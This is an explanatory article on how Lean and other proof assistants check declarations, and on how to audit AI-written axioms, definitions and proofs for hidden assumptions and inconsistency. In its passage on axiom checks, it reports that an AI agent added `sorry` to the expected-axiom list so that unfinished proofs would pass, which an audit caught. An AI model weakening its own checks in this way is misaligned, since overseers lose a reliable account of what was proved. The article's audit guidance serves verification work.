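# Auditing axioms, definitions and proofs written by AI systems in formal mathematics

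## How a proof assistant accepts a declaration

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, is a program that checks every inference in mathematics written as code. A formal development is a sequence of declarations, which include axioms, definitions, theorems and a few other kinds of item. Each declaration can use the ones before it. Auditing a development means finding out what its declarations prove and what assumptions they rely on.

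Most of this work now happens in Lean. Leonardo de Moura created the language in 2013, and a non-profit, the Lean Focused Research Organization, has developed it since 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About* page. Lean's users usually build on Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics that its community reviews. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) reports that in August the library held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, many of which software had generated. About 770 people had contributed to it. Sixty reviewers read new material, and 28 of them, the maintainers, decide what goes in.

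AI systems write faster than any such group could. In August 2026, agents running Anthropic's model Claude translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. They wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, over five times the size of Mathlib, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports 29,500 intermediate theorems in the final proof. The agents also wrote definitions for the concepts they needed. In October, OpenAI released several hundred new results with *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, and The Indian Express reported that 300 of the 719 then listed had Lean versions. The Riemann hypothesis proof of November is about 17 million lines long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The rules of one library, Tau Ceti, require AI systems to write all of the code, while people direct and review the plans.

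### Statements as types, proofs as terms

Every object in Lean has a type. The number 5 has type `Nat` (the natural numbers), written `5 : Nat`. A proposition, meaning a statement that may be true or false, is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. So proving a proposition means building an object of its type, and Lean checks a proof by working out the object's type and comparing it with the type the author stated. Logicians call this link between proofs and programs the Curry–Howard correspondence.

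Under this scheme a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that something holds for every number is a function too: it takes a number and returns a proof for that number. The complete formal object is the proof term. Here is a small Lean file with a definition, an axiom and two theorems:

```lean
def double (n : Nat) : Nat := n + n
theorem double_add (m n : Nat) : double m + n = n + double m :=
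  Nat.add_comm (double m) n
axiom double_five : double 5 = 11
theorem ten_eq_eleven : 10 = 11 := double_five
```

In the first theorem, the proposition is between the last colon and `:=`, and the proof term follows `:=`. `Nat.add_comm` is the library theorem that a + b = b + a for all natural numbers a and b. It is also a function that takes two numbers and returns a proof of the equation for those numbers. Applied to `double m` and `n`, it returns a proof of exactly the stated proposition.

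The axiom is false, since doubling 5 gives 10. Lean still accepts it, because an axiom needs no proof. The last line then uses it to prove that 10 equals 11, from which any statement follows. The *Axioms* chapter of the official Lean Language Reference warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms lead to a contradiction.

### From source text to the environment

When Lean reaches `double_add` in the file, a parser first turns the characters into a tree that records their grammatical structure. Users can add their own notation, so the same characters may have different meanings in different files. The elaborator, a large and complicated piece of software, then translates the tree into Lean's small core language. Most of its work is supplying what the author left out. For the plus sign in `double_add`, it has to determine that the sign means addition of natural numbers and insert a reference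 to that operation's definition. The elaborator also rewrites functions that call themselves, using a restricted form of recursion that always terminates.

Few authors write proof terms by hand as in the example. They usually write tactics, which are commands such as "argue by induction on n" or "simplify", and the elaborator runs these to construct the term. Tactics are metaprograms, meaning code that runs while a development is being built and can itself create declarations. Nobody has to trust a tactic, even a long and buggy one, because it has to produce a proof term for the kernel to check. Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) note in *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it. This check also makes language models useful here. In *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics*, Coretto (2026) describes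 a loop in which the model proposes many candidate proofs, the kernel rejects those that fail, and the error messages guide the next attempt.

The kernel is the part of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a declaration. For a theorem it receives four things:

- a name
- a list of universe parameters, which belong to a device that keeps any type from being a member of itself
- a type, which is the statement
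- a value, which is the proof term

*Type Checking in Lean 4*, an online guide to the kernel, describes the steps. For every declaration, the kernel checks that the name is new, that the stated type is actually a type, and that every variable in that type is bound. For a theorem, it then infers the type of the proof term and compares it with the stated type. The two may be written differently if the kernel can show by computation that they are equal. `double_five` could therefore pass as a proof of 10 = 11, because the kernel unfolds `double 5` to `5 + 5` and then to 10.

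If the comparison succeeds, Lean adds the theorem to the environment, a table that maps each name to its declaration. Later proofs can then cite the theorem without repeating its proof, as `double_add` did with `Nat.add_comm`. At the end of a file, Lean saves the new declarations to disk so that other files can import them. Declarations normally enter the environment through the kernel, but The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* acknowledges that Lean is an open system in which a metaprogram could, with some effort, insert an unchecked declaration. For this reason, a separate tool exists to run the stored file through the kernel again.

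Much of what a human reader relies on never reaches the kernel. Comments are left out, and the elaborator replaces notation and tactics with core terms. The kernel does receive a theorem's name, but uses it only as an identifier, so it would accept a theorem named `fermat_last_theorem` that states 1 = 1. The declaration has no field for what the author meant. Coretto describes the resulting certificate as a conditional guarantee that the conclusion follows from the hypotheses in the formal statement. A theorem that assumes too much therefore gets the same certificate as any other.

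Rocq works in much the same way. Isabelle and the HOL family use higher-order logic instead. In these systems, only the kernel can create an object of type "theorem", and every inference goes through it while the proof runs. They do not normally send a finished proof term to a checker.

### The kinds of declaration

A definition such as `double` names an object, and later proofs may replace the name with the object. Definitions and theorems both have a type and a value, and *Declarations*, a chapter of the kernel guide, gives one procedure for accepting both. They are used differently, since later work normally needs only a theorem's statement and not its proof. An opaque declaration also has a value, but the kernel will not unfold it.

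An axiom has a type and no value. The kernel checks only that the type is well formed. Lean comes with three standard axioms, which Mathlib relies on, and authors can add any number of others.

An author defines an inductive type by listing its constructors, which are the ways to build its members. For the natural numbers, zero is a member, and so is the successor of any member. Each inductive type also comes with a recursor, the principle that allows induction and recursion over the type. The kernel checks that the constructors have a permitted form. A structure is an inductive type with a single constructor, which bundles several pieces into one object. A group, for instance, consists of a type, an operation and proofs that the operation obeys the group laws. Lean also has four fixed declarations for quotients, which treat related objects as equal, and the kernel compares these declarations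 with types built into its code.

An author who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. The file then compiles with a warning, and Lean records that the theorem depends on an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can stand in for a proof of anything. This lets an author draft twenty lemmas and prove them in any order. But if a second theorem cites the unfinished one and has a complete proof of its own, the editor displays the usual check marks beside it, and the gap shows up only in a list of the axioms it depends on.

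### Division by zero and other total functions

In Lean, a function from numbers to numbers must be total, meaning that it returns a number for every input. Division is such a function, so 1/0 needs a value, and Lean's libraries set it to 0. For similar reasons, 2 − 5 is 0 in the natural numbers.

This convention causes no contradiction, though it looks alarming to most people at first. The law that (a/b) · b = a has the hypothesis b ≠ 0 in Lean, as on paper, so nobody can apply it when b = 0. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, points out that the convention is consistent and that many theorem provers adopt it. It also saves work. In a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Kevin Buzzard gave the standard example of (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c, which holds for every c because both sides are 0 when c = 0. Sébastien Gouëzel added that, because Mathlib sets the integral of a non-integrable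 function to 0, the change-of-variables formula holds without any check that the function is integrable.

One alternative is for division to return either a number or an explicit marker for "no value". A participant in a later thread of the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) showed how to do this in a few lines, but asked that nobody do it in Mathlib. Every later calculation would have to unpack the result. Another alternative is a logic in which statements can be undefined as well as true or false. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, objects that this would mean giving up classical logic for little in return.

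Total functions put a burden on the reader of a formal statement. A theorem that an integral equals 0 may be true only because the function has no integral, and the kernel will still accept it.

### Honest and malicious attempts

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest attempts from malicious ones. In an honest attempt, someone is trying to write a valid proof. The attempt may contain mistakes and its metaprograms may have bugs, but none of its code clearly serves only to get around the system. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the computer. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs as malicious.

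This rule for choosing checks does not depend on any theory of what a language model is trying to do. Code that nobody has read may contain a metaprogram that changes the meaning of a notation in the final theorem or adds an unchecked item to the environment. Building the development also runs its metaprograms, which can do anything an ordinary program can do on the reviewer's machine. The manual treats Lean's own check marks as sufficient for everyday work among people who trust one another. If a proof may be malicious, it recommends a separate tool that compares the submission with a statement from a trusted source and rechecks the proof independently of the submitted code.

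An audit of an AI-written development therefore has to answer four questions, none of which is fully settled when Lean accepts the code. The first is whether the axioms are consistent. The one in the example above was not, and a single line was enough to exploit it. The second is whether the definitions add hidden assumptions, for instance by listing the hard part of the conclusion among the conditions that an object must satisfy. The third is whether the kernel that accepted the proof is sound, meaning that it accepts only what its logic allows. Kernels are software and have had bugs. The fourth is whether the statement is the intended one. Avigad and colleagues give a simple example of a statement that is not. If the definition named "multiplication" does not define multiplication, a flawless proof that x times y equals y times x does not establish that multiplication is commutative.

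## Axioms: consistency and how it can be tested

A set of axioms is consistent if no one can derive both a statement and its negation from it. In Lean, deriving both would give a proof of `False`, a proposition defined as an inductive type with no constructors. Nobody can prove `False` if the axioms are consistent and the kernel is sound. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom keeps the set consistent, so people have to judge each one by other means.

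### How one contradiction proves everything

A development that proves both P and not-P can prove any statement Q. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true, and since P is also false, Q must be true. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The derivation is shorter in Lean. The recursor of `False` requires one case per constructor, and `False` has none, so the recursor turns a proof of `False` into a proof of any statement. Lean's reference manual shows this with an axiom declared as a proof of `False`, from which one line of code proves 2 = 5.

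Few authors would write that axiom by accident. An AI system formalizing a page of algebra could easily write the next one, because textbooks often leave the condition "x is not 0" to the context:

```lean
axiom mul_inv_all (x : ℝ) : x * x⁻¹ = 1

theorem zero_eq_one : (0 : ℝ) = 1 :=
  (zero_mul (0 : ℝ)⁻¹).symm.trans (mul_inv_all 0)

theorem anything (Q : Prop) : Q :=
  absurd zero_eq_one zero_ne_one
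```

Here x⁻¹ is the inverse of x. Mathlib sets the inverse of 0 to 0, as it does with division by zero. For x = 0 the axiom gives 0 · 0⁻¹ = 1, but the library theorem `zero_mul` gives 0 · 0⁻¹ = 0, because zero times any number is zero. Together they yield 0 = 1. Since the library also proves 0 ≠ 1, every proposition Q follows. The axiom would be inconsistent under a different convention too, because the same proof works whatever real number 0⁻¹ is. Mathlib's own version of the law requires x ≠ 0.

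A proof that relies on `mul_inv_all` is no evidence for its conclusion, even when the conclusion is true. An automated prover may well find the contradiction before it finds a proof that doesn't depend on it.

Two principles that are each reasonable can also contradict each other. In some programming languages, a function that works on lists of every type has to treat all types alike. It may reorder or drop items, but it cannot inspect them. Converting every item in the list therefore gives the same result whether it is done before or after applying the function. Lean's reference manual states this principle as an axiom and then refutes it. In Lean's classical logic, a function can test whether its input is a list of natural numbers, and return the empty list if it is and the original list if it is not. Suppose a list has one item, which is not a number, and a conversion turns every item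 into 42. If the conversion is done first, the function receives a list of numbers and returns the empty list. If it is done last, the result is a list containing 42. The axiom implies that these two results are equal, which is a contradiction.

The best-known failure of this kind is Gottlob Frege's. In 1893 he published the first volume of a work meant to derive arithmetic from logic alone. His Basic Law V gives every concept an object, its extension, and holds that two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. Lean accepts a direct translation:

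```lean
axiom Obj : Type
axiom extOf : (Obj → Prop) → Obj
axiom law_five (F G : Obj → Prop) :
  extOf F = extOf G ↔ ∀ x, F x ↔ G x
```

In 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege with a contradiction. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that it does not fall under", and let r be the extension of R. If r falls under R, then r is the extension of some concept F that r does not fall under. By Law V, the same things fall under F and R, so r does not fall under R. But if r does not fall under R, then R is a concept with extension r that r does not fall under, so r falls under R. Frege's second volume was already in press. He was one of the most careful logicians alive and had taken Law V to be a truth of logic, and nobody had refuted it in the nine years since the first volume appeared.

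### Lean's three standard axioms

Lean's libraries use three axioms, and almost all of Mathlib depends on them:

```lean
axiom propext {P Q : Prop} : (P ↔ Q) → P = Q
axiom Quot.sound {T : Sort u} {rel : T → T → Prop} {x y : T} :
  rel x y → Quot.mk rel x = Quot.mk rel y
axiom Classical.choice {T : Sort u} : Nonempty T → T
```

The axiom `propext` (propositional extensionality) says that two propositions are equal if they imply each other, so a proof may replace one with the other anywhere. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, gives a set-theoretic interpretation in which this is harmless. Every false proposition is the empty set and every true one is the same one-element set, so equivalent propositions are the same set.

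`Quot.sound` concerns quotients, which are types that treat related objects as equal. For example, if two natural numbers are related when they leave the same remainder on division by 7, the axiom makes 4 and 11 equal in the quotient. Lean's built-in quotient declarations do not guarantee this by themselves, because they would still make sense if the quotient were just the original type. In set theory, the members of the quotient are sets of related numbers, and 4 and 11 belong to the same set. The axiom also implies function extensionality, the rule that two functions are equal if they agree on every input.

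`Classical.choice` is Lean's form of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept as part of standard set theory. It takes a proof that a type has at least one member and returns a member. The proof does not specify which one, so Lean cannot compute the result, and authors must mark definitions whose values depend on it as `noncomputable`.

Together the axioms prove the law of the excluded middle, that every proposition p is either true or false, by an argument known as Diaconescu's theorem. Let U be the set of propositions x such that x = True or p holds, and let V be the set of propositions x such that x = False or p holds. U contains True and V contains False, so neither set is empty, and choice gives a member u of U and a member v of V. It follows from the definitions that either p holds, or u = True and v = False. In the second case u and v differ, so p must be false. If p held,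 U and V would both contain every proposition, extensionality would make them equal, and choice would give the same member for both.

### Carneiro's model

Logicians argue for the consistency of a theory by building a model, a collection of objects for which all the axioms are true. The rules of logic preserve truth, so everything the theory proves is true in the model. No contradiction is true in a model, so the theory cannot prove one. The objects usually come from another theory, and the argument then shows only that the new theory is consistent if the other one is.

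Kurt Gödel used this method for the axiom of choice. As *The Relative Consistency of the Axiom of Choice Mechanized Using Isabelle/ZF* explains, he started from ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without choice, and defined a universe L that contains only the sets that formulas can define. L satisfies ZF and the statement that every set belongs to L, and together these imply the axiom of choice. Adding choice to ZF, which gives ZFC, therefore cannot create a contradiction that ZF did not already have.

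For Lean, the corresponding result comes from a 2019 thesis by Mario Carneiro. In his model, every type is a set and its objects are the members of that set. Propositions are sets with at most one member, as in the reading of `propext` above. The difficult part is Lean's hierarchy of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. Each universe has to be closed under all of Lean's ways of building new types, and ZFC does not prove that sets this large exist. Carneiro therefore assumes inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from below by taking power sets or by combining fewer, smaller sets.

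*Lean4Lean*, a later paper by Carneiro, states the assumption precisely as ZFC plus the existence of n inaccessible cardinals for each finite n. Any one proof mentions only finitely many universes, so finitely many inaccessibles are enough for it, but no single number is enough for all proofs. The model covers the three standard axioms together, but not any axiom that an author adds. A participant in the Zulip Chat Archive recommended the thesis, in particular its corollary 6.8, to a user who wanted a reference for combining the three axioms.

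Carneiro also notes that the thesis's proof was for Lean 3 and does not directly apply to current Lean, because Lean 4 made two significant additions to the theory. One is nested inductive types, which allow a constructor to take, say, a list of members of the type being defined. The other is a rule that equates a structure with the bundle of its own components. Work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. According to *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, an abstract for a talk at the POPL 2026 conference, nobody had yet formalized the set-theoretic soundness proof. Lean now ships with verified kernels, but The Lean Language Reference still lists the soundness of Lean's logic among the assumptions that remain after its strictest check.

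The model also describes an idealized Lean. In *What is the subject reduction debate?* (Jason Rute, 2022), a discussion among Lean users, Carneiro explained that his thesis uses an ideal notion of equality by computation that no algorithm can decide. Lean's kernel approximates this notion with an algorithm that misses some equalities, so Lean may reject a term that the theory allows. This is inconvenient but doesn't threaten consistency.

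### Testing a new axiom

Ideally, a proposed axiom can be proved from axioms already accepted. The author can then change `axiom` to `theorem`, and the statement adds no new risk of inconsistency. A failed attempt is weak evidence either way, since the statement may be false, independent of the accepted axioms, or just hard to prove.

If no proof turns up, a model can show that the axiom is safe to add. Lean's reference manual has a very simple example in `axiom Nat.otherZero : Nat`, which merely names a natural number. Take any proof that uses this axiom and write 0 wherever `Nat.otherZero` occurs. The result is a proof that does not use it. A contradiction from the axiom would therefore give a contradiction in Lean without it. (The axiom still has a cost, because the kernel does not know which number it is and gets stuck when it tries to compute 4 + (otherZero + 2).)

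The same idea works for axioms that introduce a new type with operations and laws. The author lists the operations and laws as the fields of a structure and constructs one example, which the kernel checks. *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) applies the technique to Spinoza's metaphysics to show that certain premises do not imply a certain proposition. Lean cannot directly express "nobody can derive this", so the paper proves two ordinary theorems, that the premises hold in a specific model and that the proposition fails in it. A far larger example is *New Foundations is consistent*, a Lean project about a set theory that W. V. Quine proposed in 1937. The project builds a model of a related system, Tangled Type Theory. Mathematicians already knew that New Foundations is consistent if and only if Tangled Type Theory is, but the proof of that equivalence has not been formalized in Lean.

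Axioms about objects that Lean already defines are harder to test this way. The real numbers in `mul_inv_all` are fixed, so nobody can choose an interpretation of them that makes the axiom true. Testing such an axiom would require a model of Lean's whole type theory, like Carneiro's, in which the axiom also holds.

The remaining test is to look for a contradiction. A reviewer can try extreme cases such as 0, the empty type and a type with one member, and then ask a person or an AI prover to derive `False`. A derivation of `False` proves that the axioms are inconsistent, and anyone can check it. For `mul_inv_all`, trying 0 is enough. If the search finds nothing, the strength of the evidence for consistency depends on how thorough the search was. Frege's law was in print for nine years before a reader found the contradiction.

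### Consistent, independent and true

A statement is independent of a set of axioms if the axioms neither prove nor refute it. Adding either the statement or its negation to the axioms then creates no contradiction. The equation `Nat.otherZero = 0` is independent in Lean with the axiom above, because replacing `otherZero` by 0 makes it true and replacing it by 1 makes it false. The continuum hypothesis, that no set is larger than the set of natural numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers, is independent of ZFC.

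An independent statement can still be false. Logicians can code proofs as natural numbers, so "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from ZFC" is a statement about natural numbers, called Con(ZFC). If ZFC is consistent, Con(ZFC) is true, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove it. ZFC together with the negation of Con(ZFC) is then also consistent. This theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from ZFC, although no such number exists. It also proves, for each particular number, that the number does not code such a proof. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, point out that a proof in such a theory would hardly persuade anyone that its conclusion is true.

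Lean's logic is strong enough to prove Con(ZFC), so adding the negation of Con(ZFC) as an axiom would make Lean inconsistent. The Lean counterpart of adding that negation to ZFC is adding an axiom that denies the consistency of Lean's own logic. If that logic is consistent, no search will find a contradiction in the enlarged system, even though the system proves a false statement about numbers.

A theory's consistency is enough to guarantee that a theorem it proves is true if the theorem has the form logicians call Π₁. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has this form. If it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and a finite calculation would prove that. A theory that also proved the conjecture would then be inconsistent. According to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026), a Lean certificate for a Π₁ theorem depends on the consistency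 of Lean's type theory, while a certificate for any other theorem depends on the theory's soundness, meaning that what it proves is true.

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart. As usually stated, it is not Π₁, since no finite calculation could refute it. Bresolin and Mamino ask whether a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals should believe a Lean proof of the conjecture. It would not be enough to know that Lean is consistent if this set theory is. They prove the stronger result that Lean's logic and this set theory prove exactly the same sentences of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of them. The conjecture can be stated in that language, so the mathematician should believe the proof.

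The theorem depends on translating each sentence as users would expect, with Lean's `Nat` matched to the usual set-theoretic numbers. It could fail under an odd translation, because Lean can also build a model of the strange theory above, and the "numbers" in that model include one that codes a proof of 0 = 1. Second-order arithmetic can express most of the functions and sets in everyday analysis, but not claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers.

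### The limits of any test

No algorithm can decide, for every axiom, whether adding it to Lean is consistent. Consider an axiom stating that a particular computer program never stops. If the program does stop, Lean can prove this by following its steps, so adding the axiom creates a contradiction. If the program never stops, the axiom is true, and adding it creates no contradiction, assuming Lean proves only true statements of arithmetic. An algorithm for consistency would therefore also decide which programs stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. A computer can still list all possible proofs and halt if it finds a contradiction. Given unlimited time, this procedure will find a contradiction if one exists, but it can never confirm that a set of axioms is consistent.

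Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Lean's logic is such a theory. A proof of its own consistency would give no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including that it is consistent.

The theorem still allows a stronger theory to prove the consistency of a weaker one. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026), for example, proves the consistency of ZF in a type theory related to Lean's that has excluded middle but no axiom of choice. Someone who doubts the stronger theory can ask for a proof of its consistency in turn, and *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* notes that this regress has no end. Mathematicians stop at ZFC, or at ZFC with some inaccessible cardinals, because they find the picture of sets behind these axioms convincing and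 decades of intensive use have turned up no contradiction.

### Axioms that stand in for published theorems

Choice and Basic Law V are foundational axioms, proposed as basic principles from which the rest of mathematics can follow. Authors also use the `axiom` command to assume published theorems. A new proof may rely on a theorem whose own proof runs to hundreds of pages, and the author may declare that theorem as an axiom instead of formalizing its proof. Such a stand-in axiom adds no new principle to mathematics if the published proof is right and the Lean version matches the published statement. Errors often come from a mismatch between the two statements. For example, `mul_inv_all` is a textbook fact stated in Lean without its hypothesis, and the same mistake is easier to make with a theorem that has a dozen hypotheses.

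The Lean community disagrees about whether to tolerate stand-in axioms. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, would not exclude them entirely. He can imagine a proof that isolates an important earlier result too hard to verify in Lean. But he thinks every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust", so the proof soon stops being worth a reader's time. In the same discussion, Elliot Glazer imagined a website that congratulates a visitor on proving the Riemann hypothesis only if the submission compiles and uses only standard axioms. According to another participant's summary, Joseph Myers had asked for a standard tool that enforces the same rule. Mathlib's maintainers decline any contribution that declares an axiom.

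For a claimed solution to a famous problem, the strict rule seems right, since a single stand-in axiom could contain the entire difficulty. It would be a heavy burden on research that draws on a large literature, but authors have an alternative that keeps the assumption in plain view. They can make the cited theorem a hypothesis:

```lean
-- as an axiom
axiom cited : CitedTheorem
theorem main_a : Conclusion := ...

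-- as a hypothesis
theorem main_b (cited : CitedTheorem) : Conclusion := ...
```

If the Lean version of `CitedTheorem` is false and the other axioms are strong enough to refute it, assuming it as an axiom makes the whole development inconsistent, while assuming it as a hypothesis of `main_b` only makes `main_b` vacuous. However, every later theorem that uses `main_b` has to assume the hypothesis too or prove it. A command that lists axioms also does not report the hypothesis, so the reader has to find it in the theorem statement.

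*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* (2026) describes a large formalization by AI agents of a theorem behind MIP∗ = RE, a landmark of quantum complexity theory. The project needed a classical result it had not proved, so it stated that result as an explicit hypothesis. In *Almost all primes are partially regular* (2026), an AI system called AxiomProver received one estimate in ordinary language, then proved it and verified it in Lean without human help. The paper takes deeper results, such as the Herbrand–Ribet theorem, from the literature and leaves them outside Lean, and a human referee has to check how they combine with the verified estimate.

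Checks designed for AI-written proofs are unlikely to let in new foundational axioms. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service whose proof checker rejects every axiom except the standard three, including any used in place of a proof. The MIP∗ = RE project likewise compared the axioms behind its main theorems with a fixed list. In one repair session, when a check failed, an agent added `sorry` to the list of expected axioms so that unfinished proofs would pass. An audit caught the change fourteen minutes later. The project then restored the list and proved the missing lemma. Its records contain no other case of an agent loosening the list.

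## Definitions: when an addition is safe

Formal developments contain many more definitions than axioms. Paulson writes in *The concept of definition* (2025) that some early systems did not check definitions rigorously, but that people now expect even a terrible definition to leave the logic consistent. This is easy to prove for a definition like `double`, which only names an existing expression. Recursive functions and new types need further checks, which the designers of proof assistants have sometimes got wrong.

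### Conservative extensions

Let T be everything a development has accepted so far, and let T′ be T plus an addition that may introduce new names. T′ is a conservative extension of T if T proves every theorem of T′ that contains none of the new names. `False` contains no new names, so a conservative extension of a consistent theory is consistent. A consistent extension need not be conservative. If ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent when the continuum hypothesis is added, but the extension is not conservative because ZFC does not prove the hypothesis.

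Suppose a development proves a statement S using a definition `def c : A := t`, and S does not mention c. Replacing c with t throughout the proof gives a proof of S that does not use the definition. The replacement leaves S unchanged, and every step remains valid because t has the same type as c. If the proof used the fact that c equals t, this becomes t = t, which needs no definition. Several definitions can be removed in the same way, starting with the latest. The process ends because each definition mentions only earlier names.

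Nobody carries out the replacement in practice, because the proof could become enormous. If each of 30 definitions adds the one before it to itself, the last unfolds to more than a billion copies of the starting expression.

The argument requires c to be a new name that does not occur in t. Higher-order logic needs one more condition, because its definitions may contain type variables, which stand for arbitrary types. Kunčar and Popescu (2018), in *Safety and Conservativity of Definitions in HOL and Isabelle/HOL*, require every type variable in t to appear in the type of c. Otherwise an author could define a truth value c as "the type α has exactly one member". Then c would be true if α is a type with one member, and false if α is the type of truth values. According to *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019), an early version of the HOL system accepted constant definitions that led to inconsistencies.

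An author can also introduce a doubling function by axioms, which assert the equation that defines `double`:

```lean
axiom twice : Nat → Nat
axiom twice_eq (n : Nat) : twice n = n + n
```

These axioms are also conservative, for the same reason as `Nat.otherZero`. If we replace `twice` with the function that sends n to n + n, `twice_eq` becomes provable. But Lean guarantees such a replacement only for definitions, so a reviewer who lists the axioms behind a theorem has two more entries to judge. The argument doesn't work for an equation about an existing name, such as the false axiom `double_five`, because it introduces no new name to replace.

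### Recursive functions

A recursive function's definition mentions the function itself, so unfolding it might never end. Kevin Buzzard gave the example F(0) = 37 and F(n+1) = F(n+1) + 1 in reply to a Lean user in *Why does Lean enforce strict positivity in inductive defs?* (nrs, 2024). No function satisfies the second equation, and accepting it would prove 0 = 1. Proofs are also functions and objects in Lean, so unrestricted recursion would allow a circular proof, in which a proposition is used to prove itself.

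Lean avoids this by removing the recursion before the kernel checks the definition. Lean's *Recursive Definitions* describes the two main methods. If every recursive call is on a component of the input, such as n when the input is n + 1, the elaborator can rewrite the function with the recursor of the input's type. Otherwise, the author or Lean's automation has to find a quantity that gets smaller at each call and prove that it does. Both methods produce a definition that does not mention itself, so the unfolding argument applies.

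Neither method recognizes every function that terminates. Lean accepts a countdown function that splits its input into the cases 0 and n′ + 1 and calls itself on n′. It rejects a version that tests the input with the Boolean `n == 0` and calls itself on n − 1, although this version also terminates. Changing the test to the proposition `n = 0` gives the automation enough information to prove that it terminates.

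Authors can skip the termination proof by marking a function `partial`. The kernel then has access only to the function's type and never unfolds its definition. Lean also requires the return type to have a member, so a partial function cannot produce a proof of `False`. Marking a declaration `unsafe` removes more restrictions, but every declaration that refers to it must also be marked `unsafe`.

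Isabelle and the other HOL systems also translate recursion into simpler definitions. Kunčar and Popescu (2019) explain in *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* that a bug in the translation can make a correct definition fail but cannot cause an inconsistency unless the kernel has a bug too. Rocq's kernel checks termination directly, so consistency depends more on the checker being correct. Kunčar and Popescu mention an error in Rocq's termination checker that went unnoticed for 17 years and made the system inconsistent with propositional extensionality, one of Lean's standard axioms.

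### Inductive types and strict positivity

Unfolding cannot remove an inductive type, because no earlier expression can replace it. In *kernel extension*, Breitner (2024) suggests thinking of an inductive declaration as a bundle of axioms for the type, its constructors and its recursor. The kernel therefore has to make sure that a type with those constructors can exist.

One can picture an inductive type as growing in stages. For the natural numbers, the first stage contains 0, the next adds the successor of 0, and so on, and the finished type contains whatever appears at some stage. This works if every member that a constructor can build at one stage remains valid at all later ones. The standard counterexample has a constructor that takes a function from the type itself to `False`:

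```lean
inductive Bad where
  | mk : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

`Bad` starts empty, so there is a function from `Bad` to `False`, and `mk` turns that function into a member of `Bad`. Once `Bad` has a member, no function from `Bad` to `False` can exist, including the one used to make that member.

Lean's kernel rejects the declaration. Agda's *Data Types*, a manual page for another proof assistant based on type theory, shows what would follow if the check were off. In Lean's notation the derivation is two lines long:

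```lean
-- possible only if the kernel accepted Bad
def selfApp : Bad → False
  | .mk f => f (.mk f)
theorem boom : False := selfApp (.mk selfApp)
```

Every member b of `Bad` has the form `mk f`, where f is a function from `Bad` to `False`. Applying f to b gives a proof of `False`. This works for every b, so it defines a function from `Bad` to `False`, named `selfApp` in the code. Applying `mk` to `selfApp` gives a member of `Bad`, and applying `selfApp` to that member proves `False`. The definition of `selfApp` is not recursive, so a termination check on recursive functions would not have caught the problem. But evaluating the last line never terminates, because `selfApp (mk selfApp)` reduces to itself.

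The strict positivity rule excludes `Bad`. A constructor of a type T may take members of T or functions that return them, such as `Nat → T`, but not a function that has T anywhere in the type of an argument. Lean's *Inductive Types* also permits T inside an existing inductive type, as in a tree whose constructor takes a list of trees. Checking these nested types is complicated. The kernel translates them into mutual inductive types, which Breitner wrote in 2024 would be high on his list of places to look for a soundness bug. Lean 4.34 closed a gap in the nested case (Lean, 2026).

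The word "strictly" also excludes a less obvious case, a type A with a constructor that takes an argument of type `(A → Prop) → Prop`. A function from A to `Prop` amounts to a subset of A, so the constructor takes a set of subsets of A. It produces a different member of A for each such set, so A would have at least as many members as there are sets of its subsets, which Georg Cantor proved impossible.

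*Impredicative Inductives Need Not be Strictly Positive* (2024) works this out in Rocq with the positivity check disabled. For each subset P of A, applying the constructor to the set that contains only P gives a member f(P) of A. Different subsets give different members, just as different concepts had different extensions in Frege's system, so Russell's argument applies. Let P₀ contain every f(P) that does not belong to P. Then f(P₀) belongs to P₀ exactly when it does not.

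The paradox also depends on `Prop` allowing the definition of P₀ to refer to all subsets of A, including P₀ itself. Sjöberg observes in *Why must inductive types be strictly positive?* that Agda does not allow this. Strict positivity therefore rejects some types that would be harmless, but a simple rule is easier to check and trust.

An auditor should find out whether the positivity check was on. Agda has a one-line instruction that turns it off for a chosen type, but according to Agda's *Positivity Checking*, the instruction is not allowed in safe mode. Lean's equivalent is again the `unsafe` marking, and ordinary theorems cannot use a type marked this way.

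### Universe levels

In Lean's hierarchy of universes, `Nat` belongs to `Type`, `Type` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on without end. Rocq has a similar hierarchy because, according to its *Calculus of Inductive Constructions*, a theory in which the universe `Set` belongs to itself is inconsistent.

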